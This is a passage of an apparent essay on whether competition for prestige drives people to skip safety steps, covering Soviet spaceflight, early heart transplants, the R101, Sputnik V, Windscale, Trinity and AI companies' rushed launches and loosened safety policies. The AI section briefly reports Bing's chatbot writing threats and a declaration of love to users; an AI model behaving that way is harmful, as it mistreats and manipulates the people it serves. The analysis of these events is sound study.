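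Korolev increased the risk by refusing to test the first stage with dummy stages on top. He apparently used to ask his colleagues how he could show his face if the rocket took off carrying dummies. NASA also flew its first Saturn V with all its stages live, but it had fired every stage on the ground beforehand.

To make up for the missing test, the bureau designed a control system to shut down any engine that began to fail, and planned to estimate the first stage's behaviour from ground firings of the second, which had eight engines. It did not test every engine either. Engineers would pick six from a batch and fire two, and if both passed, the other four could fly.

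All four N1 rockets that flew, between 1969 and 1972, failed before the first stage had finished firing. No cosmonauts died because nobody was aboard, but the decision kept the Soviets from landing people on the Moon.

The three views have so far been discussed with little reference to lack of money, which changes the case for the glory view. Shortcuts save money as well as time. A leader who wants prestige only mildly will not pay to achieve a space first safely, but may welcome one achieved cheaply, and the engineers then have to find the savings. Kennedy, by contrast, wanted a Moon landing enough to pay for test stands. A weak desire for glory may therefore do more damage than a strong one if the leader also controls the budget.

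### Soyuz 1

Neither Khrushchev nor Korolev seems to have been the main source of the risks, because the programme did not become more careful without them. Khrushchev fell from power the day after Voskhod 1 landed, and Korolev died in 1966, but the programme still launched Soyuz 1 with Komarov aboard in April 1967.

In *Fifty years later* (The Space Review, 2017), Siddiqi reconstructs the flight from diaries and recordings of the radio traffic. Mishin, who had taken over the bureau, had tried three uncrewed tests of Soyuz. The first craft failed to point the right way for its return and was lost. The second never left the ground, and its rocket blew up the launch pad. The third came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake. Mishin's bureau then planned to launch Komarov alone and three more cosmonauts a day later, although the obvious next step was a fourth uncrewed test. The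 two craft would dock, and two of the cosmonauts would climb through open space from one to the other, which nobody had done before.

The Soviets had flown no crew for two years, while NASA had flown ten in Gemini. May Day was close, and November would bring the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, which Time's *Death of a Cosmonaut* mentioned within days of the crash. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, was also about to meet other communist leaders at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia. Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Party, reportedly pressed Mishin to fly on the eve of that meeting.

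Mishin asked the designers of each system for their opinion, and most recommended going straight to a crewed flight. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head in the bureau, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing. Two generals, Aleksandr Mrykin and Anatoly Kirillov, objected at other stages. The Space Review reports that the majority overruled all three.

Others kept their doubts to themselves. On 25 March Kamanin told the commission in charge of the defence industry that he and his colleagues had "full confidence" in the flight. Three weeks later he wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident but saw no grounds strong enough to object.

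Trouble began on the first orbit, when one of the two solar panels did not open. Sensors Komarov needed to point the craft also failed. Controllers cancelled the second launch. After two failed attempts to return, Komarov lined the craft up by hand, using a procedure he had never trained for, and fired the engine correctly. Then the main parachute stuck in its container, and the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute that had not detached. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

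The official investigators concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container once its lid was off, jamming the parachute inside. Some engineers believed that factory workers had baked the capsule's heat protection without first fitting the containers, which left their inner walls rough and sticky. Siddiqi notes that not even the people who opposed the launch had thought of the parachute. At least four drop tests had not revealed the problem. The uncrewed flights did not reveal it either, because only one capsule had got as far as landing, and the hole in that one had let the pressure even out.

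The fault was unexpected, but that does not excuse the launch, because test flights are meant to catch unexpected faults. The second Soyuz had the same defect, and Siddiqi concludes that its crew would almost certainly have died too. One more uncrewed flight with an intact capsule would very probably have revealed the defect, so more flight testing would have been the right remedy even though Prudnikov was worried about a different part.

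### The 203 faults and the willing pilot

*Starman*, a biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, tells a more dramatic story. In it, Gagarin and senior technicians found 203 structural problems in Soyuz 1 and listed them in a ten-page memo that nobody dared to show Brezhnev. The book also says Komarov knew he would die, but flew because Gagarin was his backup and would have had to take his place. Vice's *When Soyuz 1 Fell to Earth* presents the 203 faults as fact, while IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space* calls the claims heavily disputed.

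The new claims in *Starman* depend on Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer. According to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*, nobody had verified his account, and historians had not heard of him before. The book also wrongly describes Komarov crying with rage as he fell, when on the recordings he is calm until contact ends. In Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, Siddiqi also rejects the idea that Brezhnev came up with the docking mission, which engineers had been planning since 1965.

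On 14 April, nine days before the launch, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft to the commission in charge of the flight, according to The Space Review. This neither confirms nor rules out the figure of 203, and some of the anomalies may have been trivial. But it does not fit the story of a suppressed memo very well, because the officials had heard a long list of faults in a meeting and still went ahead.

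Komarov, too, seems to have been willing to take the risk. Smithsonian magazine reports that, according to Mishin's notes, Komarov pressed for a quick move to crewed flights, and that Mishin's deputy heard the same impatience from Gagarin. Kamanin was even pleased when controllers struggled with the uncrewed craft, because it showed how useful a pilot would be. In another account, Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his medals and rank unless he flew. Both accounts could be partly true, since a man may badly want to fly and also know he would be punished for refusing. When controllers cancelled the second launch, two of its cosmonauts complained of excessive caution.

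Komarov wanted to fly, which makes it less likely that anyone forced him into the capsule, but his willingness does not make the launch a reasoned risk like Apollo 8, where NASA first repaired the faults it knew about.

### Glory, money and the calendar

Voskhod 1 was clearly a prestige flight by the secrecy test. A one-day flight with three men had little practical use, and officials gave an old capsule a new name, obviously with an audience in mind. But the government was also secretly paying for spy satellites. While Korolev's team was borrowing a capsule from a museum, factories were building dozens of similar ones for those satellites.

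The same test gives an odder result for Korolev himself, whose desire to win looks more like the private rivalry of the German pilots than like prestige in the strict sense. The state kept his name secret, so he could not become famous for any first, and he does not seem to have minded much. The journalist Yaroslav Golovanov thought Korolev secretly enjoyed reading foreign guesses about who the chief designer was. But Korolev's remark about showing his face suggests that he cared what his colleagues thought.

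The Soviet Union would probably not have built Voskhod without a rival. Korolev had planned to fly single cosmonauts until Soyuz was ready, and only Gemini made that plan look inadequate. If coming second had brought the same rewards, he could have waited for Soyuz, which would have carried three people more safely.

Soyuz 1 is different, because NASA had stopped flying crews after the Apollo fire in January 1967 and was not about to beat the Soviets to anything in April. In March Kamanin had told Polish radio that the Americans had died because of unnecessary haste, and that his own side was in no such hurry. The anniversaries and the summit explain the launch date better than the American halt does. The Soviets may have seen the halt as a chance to catch up, but it would last for months, so they did not need to launch before May Day. The anniversaries and the summit were occasions for display,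 so the pressure still came from a desire for prestige.

The Soviet case therefore supports O'Keefe's claim, at least for risks to a few lives, but the popular account blames the wrong culprit. People at several levels wanted space firsts, and some of them knew the dangers in detail.

There is less evidence that the Soviets were after military advantage. Siddiqi describes the crewed flights as a bonus for a state whose main concern was to match American missiles, and the defence ministry never found a use for the N1. Money did matter to the designers. The Russian historian Georgy Vetrov says Korolev agreed to build Voskhod only if Khrushchev made a firmer commitment to the Moon. Sergei Khrushchev dismisses this claim as stupid, but Korolev does seem to have got such a promise in March 1964, a few weeks after the order for Voskhod. If Vetrov is right, Voskhod brought Khrushchev prestige and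 Korolev a budget. Chelomey wanted that budget too, and in August 1964 he won the contract to fly a cosmonaut around the Moon, while Korolev got the landing.

The organisational view is strongest for Soyuz 1, where a majority could outvote a specialist on his own subject and a general could hide his doubts from the officials who needed to hear them. Mishin described the problem in 1990, apparently without recognising it. He said that his superiors had always hurried his bureau, but he denied that this had caused mistakes, because no supervisor would have approved the flight unless he was certain that his own system would work. But each supervisor answered for only one system, and the flight itself was the only full test of all the systems together.

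## Whether people risk more than a few lives to be first

Voskhod 1 could have killed three people, and Khrushchev would have lost little if it had. People may therefore take risks for prestige only when they would lose little themselves. In the earlier calculation, *b* was the added chance of an accident and *L* the loss to the person deciding, which may not match the number of people endangered. A minister who boards an unsafe airship may die with everyone else on it, while a president who approves a vaccine too early may endanger millions of people without being in danger himself.

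### A hundred heart transplants in a year

On 3 December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human heart transplant. His patient, Louis Washkansky, died 18 days later. Cooper (2018), in *Christiaan Barnard*, describes almost hourly news coverage of Washkansky's progress.

Adrian Kantrowitz, who had abandoned an attempt the year before, operated in Brooklyn three days after Barnard. According to *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, his patient was a baby who lived for six and a half hours. An adult whose heart he replaced the next month also died within hours. Dozens of teams followed, and surgeons around the world performed more than 100 heart transplants in 1968. Only about a third of the patients lived longer than three months.

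Most of what these teams skipped was further laboratory work. Surgeons knew how to sew in a heart but could not reliably stop the patient's immune system from rejecting it. Later accounts disagree about how ready the field was. *History of Heart Transplantation* holds that researchers had found reasonable solutions to the main problems by the mid-1960s, but *Heart Transplant* describes important questions as still open when Barnard operated. The deaths of 1968 suggest that most teams were not ready.

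*Christiaan Neethling Barnard* (Stolf, 2026) recounts that Euryclides de Jesus Zerbini, a surgeon in São Paulo, had twice considered a heart transplant premature when others proposed it. The day after Barnard's operation, he began meeting his team to prepare for one. Nobody had learned anything new about rejection overnight, but Zerbini had learned that the surgery could work and that the public would accept it, so a wish for glory is not the only possible explanation. He also took almost six months to prepare. His patient, the first in Latin America to receive a heart transplant, died after 28 days.

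Barnard had already performed the world's first human-to-human heart transplant, but other surgeons could still be the first in their own countries. They risked little themselves, because their patients were usually close to death already, and a surgeon whose patient died could say that there had been no other hope. These transplants fit the idea that people take risks for prestige when they have little to lose.

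Most teams stopped within a few years because their patients kept dying, often of rejection or of infections that anti-rejection drugs made worse. A few continued, notably Norman Shumway's at Stanford, and the operation became common only in the 1980s, when surgeons had better drugs. Barnard's results had been unusually good. Four of the first ten patients at his hospital lived for more than a year, and two of them lived for 13 and 23 years (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009, *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*). The operation could therefore succeed in 1968, but few of the surgeons who hurried to perform it could do it well.

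### The minister aboard the R101

The R101 was a British hydrogen airship 777 feet (237 m) long. The Air Ministry built it to carry passengers and mail to India and other parts of the empire, while a private company built a competitor, the R100. Lord Thomson, the minister for aviation, launched the scheme in 1924. On 4 October 1930 he left for India aboard the R101. Early the next morning it crashed near Beauvais, in France, and burned. The accident killed 48 of the 54 people aboard, including Thomson and most of the airship's designers.

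Workers had just added a new section to the airship because it could not lift enough. According to *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2015), the airship's captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted a 24-hour test flight, with long periods at high speed, followed by an inspection of the whole structure. He got a flight of just under 17 hours and no inspection. An oil cooler failed, so the crew could not try the airship at full speed, and the weather was too good to show how it would cope with a storm. The Air Ministry still certified the airship as airworthy, before scientists had finished studying how the extra length would affect its handling.

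Officials had received more specific warnings that summer. The gasbags were rubbing against the framework at thousands of points, and in July an inspector named McWade refused to recommend extending the airship's permit to fly until someone dealt with the problem. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) reports that senior officials overruled him and relied on padding. A June memo had warned that the fabric covers of both airships might have no margin of safety in rough air, and its writer questioned whether "the need to fulfil public expectation" justified the risk of a long flight. Nobody passed the memo up to the ministry. Workers later replaced most of the R101's cover but left an old part near the front, and most experts think the cover tore there over Beauvais.

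The departure date was set to fit the minister's schedule. On 29 August Thomson and two officials agreed to aim to leave by 4 October. He expected to be back in London on the 20th, in time for the Imperial Conference, where the empire's leaders were to discuss the future of aviation. Arriving from India by air would have been a triumph for Thomson and his government. Prestige was not the only reward, since Thomson also hoped to become viceroy of India and the engineers wanted money for larger airships. The R100 had flown to Canada and back that summer, so the government's own team had a rival to match.

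Thomson had promised in public that nobody would have to rush. Gratton finds that officials softened each warning as they passed it up, so Thomson heard mild concern at most. The official inquiry concluded that the R101 would not have left that evening if not for reasons of public policy, though it blamed a general eagerness to prove the airship's worth more than any direct order. John Moore-Brabazon, who assisted the inquiry, put "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" at the top of a list in his notes. Peter Masefield, whose research Davison draws on, thought that Thomson would have accepted a 12-hour delay for better weather. If so, the men at the airfield gave way to pressure that they had partly imagined.

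The R101 is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take only small risks for prestige, because Thomson and most of the officials who had softened the warnings were aboard, risking their own lives. But they do not seem to have thought they were in much danger. Maurice Dean, a young official at the time, remembered that safety was the one thing nobody worried about. Even in the last hours the captain seems to have been calm. In The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry, March 1931*, the judges reason that he cannot have known of serious trouble at 2 a.m., because the men going off duty went to bed as usual.

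The prospect of a terrible loss does little to restrain someone who thinks it will not happen. Thomson's *L* was as large as it could be, but his colleagues had kept his estimate of *b* low. The glory view and the organisational view therefore both help explain this case. The date mattered because Thomson wanted a triumphant arrival, and the hierarchy kept him from learning how dangerous it would be to meet it.

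The accident also ended the programme the engineers had hoped to save. MacDonald told the House of Commons afterwards, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, that the government obviously had to review its whole airship policy. The government soon gave up airships and scrapped the R100.

### A vaccine named after a satellite

On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was the first country to approve a vaccine against COVID-19. Its backers called it Sputnik V, after the satellite. *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* notes that the approval came only 55 days after clinical trials began.

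Those trials had involved fewer than 100 volunteers, enough to detect common side effects and show that the vaccine produced antibodies, but too few to show that it prevented illness or to reveal rare dangers. That takes a phase III trial, in which researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. Russia approved the vaccine before its phase III trial had begun, and scientists criticised the decision in several leading journals, according to *Current State of the First COVID-19 Vaccines*.

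The risk fell on potentially millions of healthy people. Putin said one of his daughters had already taken the vaccine, which may have shown real confidence but was also good publicity.

Unlike a three-man spaceflight, a working vaccine could prevent many deaths for every month it arrived sooner, so a government could reasonably accept some risk to speed it up. There was also a market for it, and the state fund that financed Sputnik V said on the day of the announcement that about 20 countries had asked for a billion doses. The prize-and-position view can therefore explain much of the hurry, especially since Western companies were already running their own phase III trials.

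Russia approved its vaccine in August but began mass vaccination only in December, a few days before Britain, which had waited for the results of a large trial. Russia could have waited too and lost little time. Early approval let it claim to be first, start seeking orders sooner and vaccinate a relatively small number of people in the meantime. Prestige is therefore a good explanation for why Russia approved the vaccine when it did, though not for why it developed one.

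The vaccine itself seems to have been good. The phase III trial began on 7 September, and its researchers later reported an efficacy of 91.4%, based on 18,794 people, as *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs* records. An efficacy of 91.4% means that vaccinated people were about 91% less likely to fall ill than those given a placebo. Some outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and asked for the underlying data. Even if the figures are right, they do not justify the August decision, because nobody could have known them then.

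The early approval may have harmed trust more than health. In a poll by Russia's Levada Centre, only 34% of Russians were willing to take Sputnik V. *The Perception and Attitudes toward COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that people surveyed in Poland trusted it least of eight vaccines that the European Union had not authorised. Neither result isolates the effect of the early approval. Many Russians distrusted their government anyway, Poles have other reasons to be wary of Russia, and more than half of those in the Polish survey had never heard of some of the other vaccines. But a vaccine protects a country only if people take it, so if the early approval made even a few per cent of Russians refuse, it could have caused more deaths than any side effect.

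### The fire at Windscale

The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Fans blew air through channels in a huge stack of graphite blocks, past uranium fuel in aluminium cans. On 10 October 1957 workers discovered that fuel in the first reactor was burning, and they put the fire out with water the next day. The fire killed nobody at the time, but radioactive material drifted over the countryside, and the authorities had to pour away milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres. One estimate puts eventual cancer deaths at about 100, though studies of the people exposed suggest fewer.

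In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and by 1957 it feared that an international ban on testing might come before the bomb was ready. The weapons designers wanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Building a new reactor to make it would have taken too long, so the operators at Windscale loaded cans of lithium and magnesium into the reactor there, where neutrons turned some of the lithium into tritium. The lithium also absorbed neutrons that the reactor needed to keep running, so they added slightly enriched uranium to compensate. Lithium and magnesium both burn easily, and some of the staff warned of the danger.

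The dates contradict a stronger version of the story, also popular, in which the first British hydrogen bomb test failed, the government turned to a different design that needed far more tritium, and Windscale's managers took new risks to supply it. The first test was on 15 May 1957, and the other design, Orange Herald, exploded on 31 May. Nobody could have made the tritium for it in 16 days. Workers did trim the cooling fins on the fuel cans to get more out of the reactors, but they first did so in 1950, four years before the decision to build a hydrogen bomb.

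The fire started during maintenance. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, which stores energy that can later escape as sudden heat. From time to time the operators heated the reactor to release this energy, although they had no proper manual for the procedure. On 8 October they thought the graphite was cooling too soon and heated it again, but their instruments were not in the hottest places. The official inquiry blamed this second heating, which probably burst a can of uranium, although the inquiry could not rule out that a can of lithium and magnesium had burst instead.

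The bomb programme therefore made the reactor more dangerous and harder to shut down for long periods, but it did not clearly cause the fire. The missing instructions and badly placed instruments fit the organisational view at least as well.

It is also hard to say how much of the hurry was about prestige. Britain had a strategic reason, which was to deter the Soviet Union, but it also wanted the United States to treat it as an equal. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had argued for a British atomic bomb in 1946 partly because he resented the way his American counterpart had spoken to him. Such standing also had a practical use. American law had cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, and the government hoped that a hydrogen bomb would restore it. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1958.

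The government's publicity suggests that appearances mattered. It let newspapers report the tests of May and June 1957 as hydrogen bomb tests, although Orange Herald got little or none of its power from fusion. After the fire, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the inquiry's full report secret, partly because he feared that it would put the Americans off. He evidently cared a great deal about a reputation for competence, but he wanted it to get something from them, so Windscale is better evidence for the pursuit of strategic advantage than of glory.

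The farmers near Windscale bore more of the risk of building the bomb than the ministers in London did. They had some protection because the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted, late in construction, on expensive filters at the top of the chimneys. Colleagues called the filters Cockcroft's Follies, but they trapped much of the radioactive dust from the reactor fire in 1957.

### A bomb at half power

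On 30 October 1961 a Soviet bomber over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya dropped the most powerful weapon ever exploded. Its force was at least 50 million tons of TNT, more than three times that of the largest American test. The bomb weighed 27 tonnes and was too cumbersome to be much use in a war. Khrushchev had announced the test at a Communist Party congress, during a confrontation with the West over Berlin.

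By the secrecy test, this was a display, since exploding the bomb unnoticed would have defeated the purpose. But it may have been meant to frighten people more than to impress them. In 1961 Khrushchev had far fewer long-range missiles than he had claimed, and the bomb's size may have been intended to distract from their number. The explosion gave his government a record and may also have made Washington more cautious.

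The designers had planned a bomb twice as powerful. A layer of uranium around the fusion fuel would have supplied about half of its energy and most of its fallout, much of which would probably have landed on Soviet territory. They replaced the uranium with lead, which also gave the bomber's crew a better chance of escaping.

The Soviets thus took a major precaution during a show of strength. They lost very little prestige by it, because 50 megatons was still a record by a wide margin and Khrushchev could boast that his scientists knew how to make 100. On Voskhod 1, a comparable precaution, such as putting spacesuits back in, would have meant leaving one man on the ground and giving up the first three-man flight. People may be willing to be careful as long as they can still come first.

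Even at half power, the test was harmful. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's designers, had calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause thousands of deaths around the world, spread over thousands of years. In July 1961 he urged Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues. If Sakharov's estimate was roughly right, the test would kill far more people than any accident at Windscale could have. But nobody could ever identify the victims, so the deaths could not count against the people responsible.

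### Whether the sky could burn

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, raised the possibility of a much larger disaster. Three years earlier, J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller asked whether a bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

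Bethe soon found reasons to think that this could not happen. A fire of this kind spreads only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air loses it, mainly as radiation. The physicists could therefore compare the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy released

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out by itself. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret 1946 report. They assumed that nitrogen would react far more readily than was likely, and still found that the factor never fell below about 1.6, a level it reached only at temperatures no bomb then planned could produce.

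Arthur Compton, who had overseen the early research, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe always maintained that there had been no chance at all. The threshold in Compton's story is less cautious than it sounds, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

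A calculation can also be wrong. The 1946 report recommended further work because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The safety margin in the atmosphere calculation was much wider, and several physicists had checked the reasoning, but they could still have missed a reaction.

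Still, the physicists at Trinity took the greatest danger seriously. They identified it themselves, worked out what would have to be true for it to happen, and went ahead only once they were satisfied that it was not true. By the definition used here, they took a reasoned risk rather than cutting a corner. They had a strong reason to be careful, since they and their families would have died too. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) places most of the leading scientists in the bunkers at the test site, which would not have protected them.

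The organisers of the Trinity test were less careful with people living nearby. In June 1945 two physicists warned that fallout could be dangerous well beyond the site. Jack Hubbard, the project's chief meteorologist, preferred other dates because thunderstorms were likely on 16 July. But, as with the R101, a conference set the date. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. The organisers delayed the test by an hour and a half to let the storm pass. They had soldiers ready to evacuate people but evacuated nobody, even though some families nearby received substantial doses of radiation.

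Trinity is weak evidence about glory, however. The army kept the test secret and told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. The reward was a weapon for the war against Japan, which was continuing after Germany's surrender. So the most dangerous possibility anyone considered in these cases came up in a project where prestige was a minor motive at best. No case here shows anyone knowingly accepting a sizeable chance of a national or global disaster to be admired.

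That gap may mean that prestige is too weak a motive for such a risk, or just that few people have ever had the opportunity to take one. The R101 suggests that a leader might take a very large risk for prestige without knowing it, if the people who understand the danger play it down.

### The races that nobody studies

All of these cases are famous, most of them because something went wrong or nearly did. So, like the Shuttle inquiries, they can show that a motive sometimes contributes to a disaster, but not how often it does.

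Two sorts of race are missing. In one sort, people were reckless but escaped disaster, as on the R100's flight to Canada. Nevil Shute Norway, an engineer on the project, wrote that neither the R100 nor its sister ship, the R101, was ready for a long flight, and that his own team had "got away with it". Davison quotes the remark, but few people would know of the R100's risk if the R101 had not burned. Leaving out lucky escapes makes racing look safer than it is.

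In other races, people were careful and no disaster followed, so there was little to write about. On 8 September 2020, four weeks after Russia's announcement, the heads of nine Western drug companies promised not to seek approval for a COVID-19 vaccine until it had passed a large trial. They were competing for the same enormous market, and President Trump was pressing for a vaccine before the November election. The promise required little sacrifice, since regulators were going to demand such trials anyway and a vaccine that the public distrusted would have sold badly. Still, the companies ran the trials even though they were racing. Leaving out cases like this makes racing look more dangerous than it is.

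Nobody knows which omission matters more. To find out, researchers would need a list of races compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended. Hill and Stein could make such a list for proteins because every structure goes into the same archive, but there is no such archive for airships, reactors or bombs.

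## What AI companies have skipped, and for what reward

AI companies leave a fuller record of their races than airship builders did, because they publish dated rules and test results that outsiders can compare with what the companies do. Most leading companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. They usually publish a system card (or model card) with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. By the definition used here, a company cuts a corner if it breaks its own framework, but not if it loosens the framework first, even if it ends up taking the same risk.

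### Launches timed against a rival

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it attracted enormous attention. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented one for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would now show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." His wish for people to know is good evidence that he wanted prestige. But Microsoft also stood to gain money, since it estimated that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion, and Google had most of that market.

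Neither launch went smoothly. Bing's chatbot wrote threats to some early users and a declaration of love to a reporter, and Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

Both companies also seem to have bypassed an internal check. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review new models before release. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. At Google, according to Bloomberg, the AI governance lead Jen Gennai overruled members of her own team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment.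 If her account is right, those leaders at least knew about the objections, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch.

Anthropic had been more patient. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and held it back for safety research. By its own account, it began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. It may have given up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot, though nobody could have known then how famous ChatGPT would be.

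The launch of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 gives clearer evidence that a company chose a date with a rival in mind. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI gave its safety staff nine days to test the model because executives wanted to present it before Google's annual developer conference and draw attention away from Google. OpenAI presented it on 13 May, the day before the conference. The company told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A week's delay would probably have lost OpenAI few sales, so attention is the most likely reason for the date, though attention also helps a company find customers.

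### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may well be true of tests a computer can run overnight, but it does not address dangers that take people a long time to find.

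Some companies also published their reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first model card about three weeks later. The company described the early release as experimental and said it was keeping the promises on openness it had made to governments in Seoul the year before. Sixty British politicians disagreed in an open letter. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July but published a model card only in August. When a report is late, millions of people can use a model before outsiders can check whether the company tested it properly, though the delay does not prove that anyone skipped a test.

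In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each danger level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, without having defined the fourth as fully as promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but left it out of its main list of changes. Because of the revision, Anthropic did not break the rule in force in 2025, but few outsiders would have noticed that the rule had changed.

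At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy went further than most such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one without an unconditional promise to pause.

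Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for easing the company's safety restrictions. It argues that the total danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops and the others do not, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

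In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added practical reasons. It had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. It could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic also complained that governments had become less interested in safety rules, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One of these requirements was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considered not yet possible.

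Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It calls its new safety goals public targets rather than hard commitments. It will follow some of the stricter measures if it is confident that its competitors are following them too.

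Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risks from AI, argued in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

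Anthropic reasons almost exactly like someone in the worked example who sets *d*, the danger added by their own haste, close to zero because a reckless rival will probably cause the disaster anyway. This reasoning supports the prize-and-position view. Anthropic doesn't cite glory as a reason, but a company would be unlikely to do so. Anthropic openly removed its constraint before it had to obey it, whereas a Shuttle manager kept waiving one that was still formally in force. Removing the constraint openly is more honest but leaves the public with less protection against the same pressure.

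The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found large differences in behaviour among companies in the same race. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The French company Mistral came last, and it, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all received failing grades. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. Meta improved even though it was behind, whereas the models of racing might lead one to expect the worst conduct from companies in that position. Leadership and company culture evidently matter as well as the race.

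### A resignation and a public accusation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. The posts drew more than 100 million views.

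Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. That makes him more credible, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the spokesperson also said Anthropic had been the first to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

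Coxon's account is therefore stronger evidence of motive than of misconduct. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped people justify pushing ahead.

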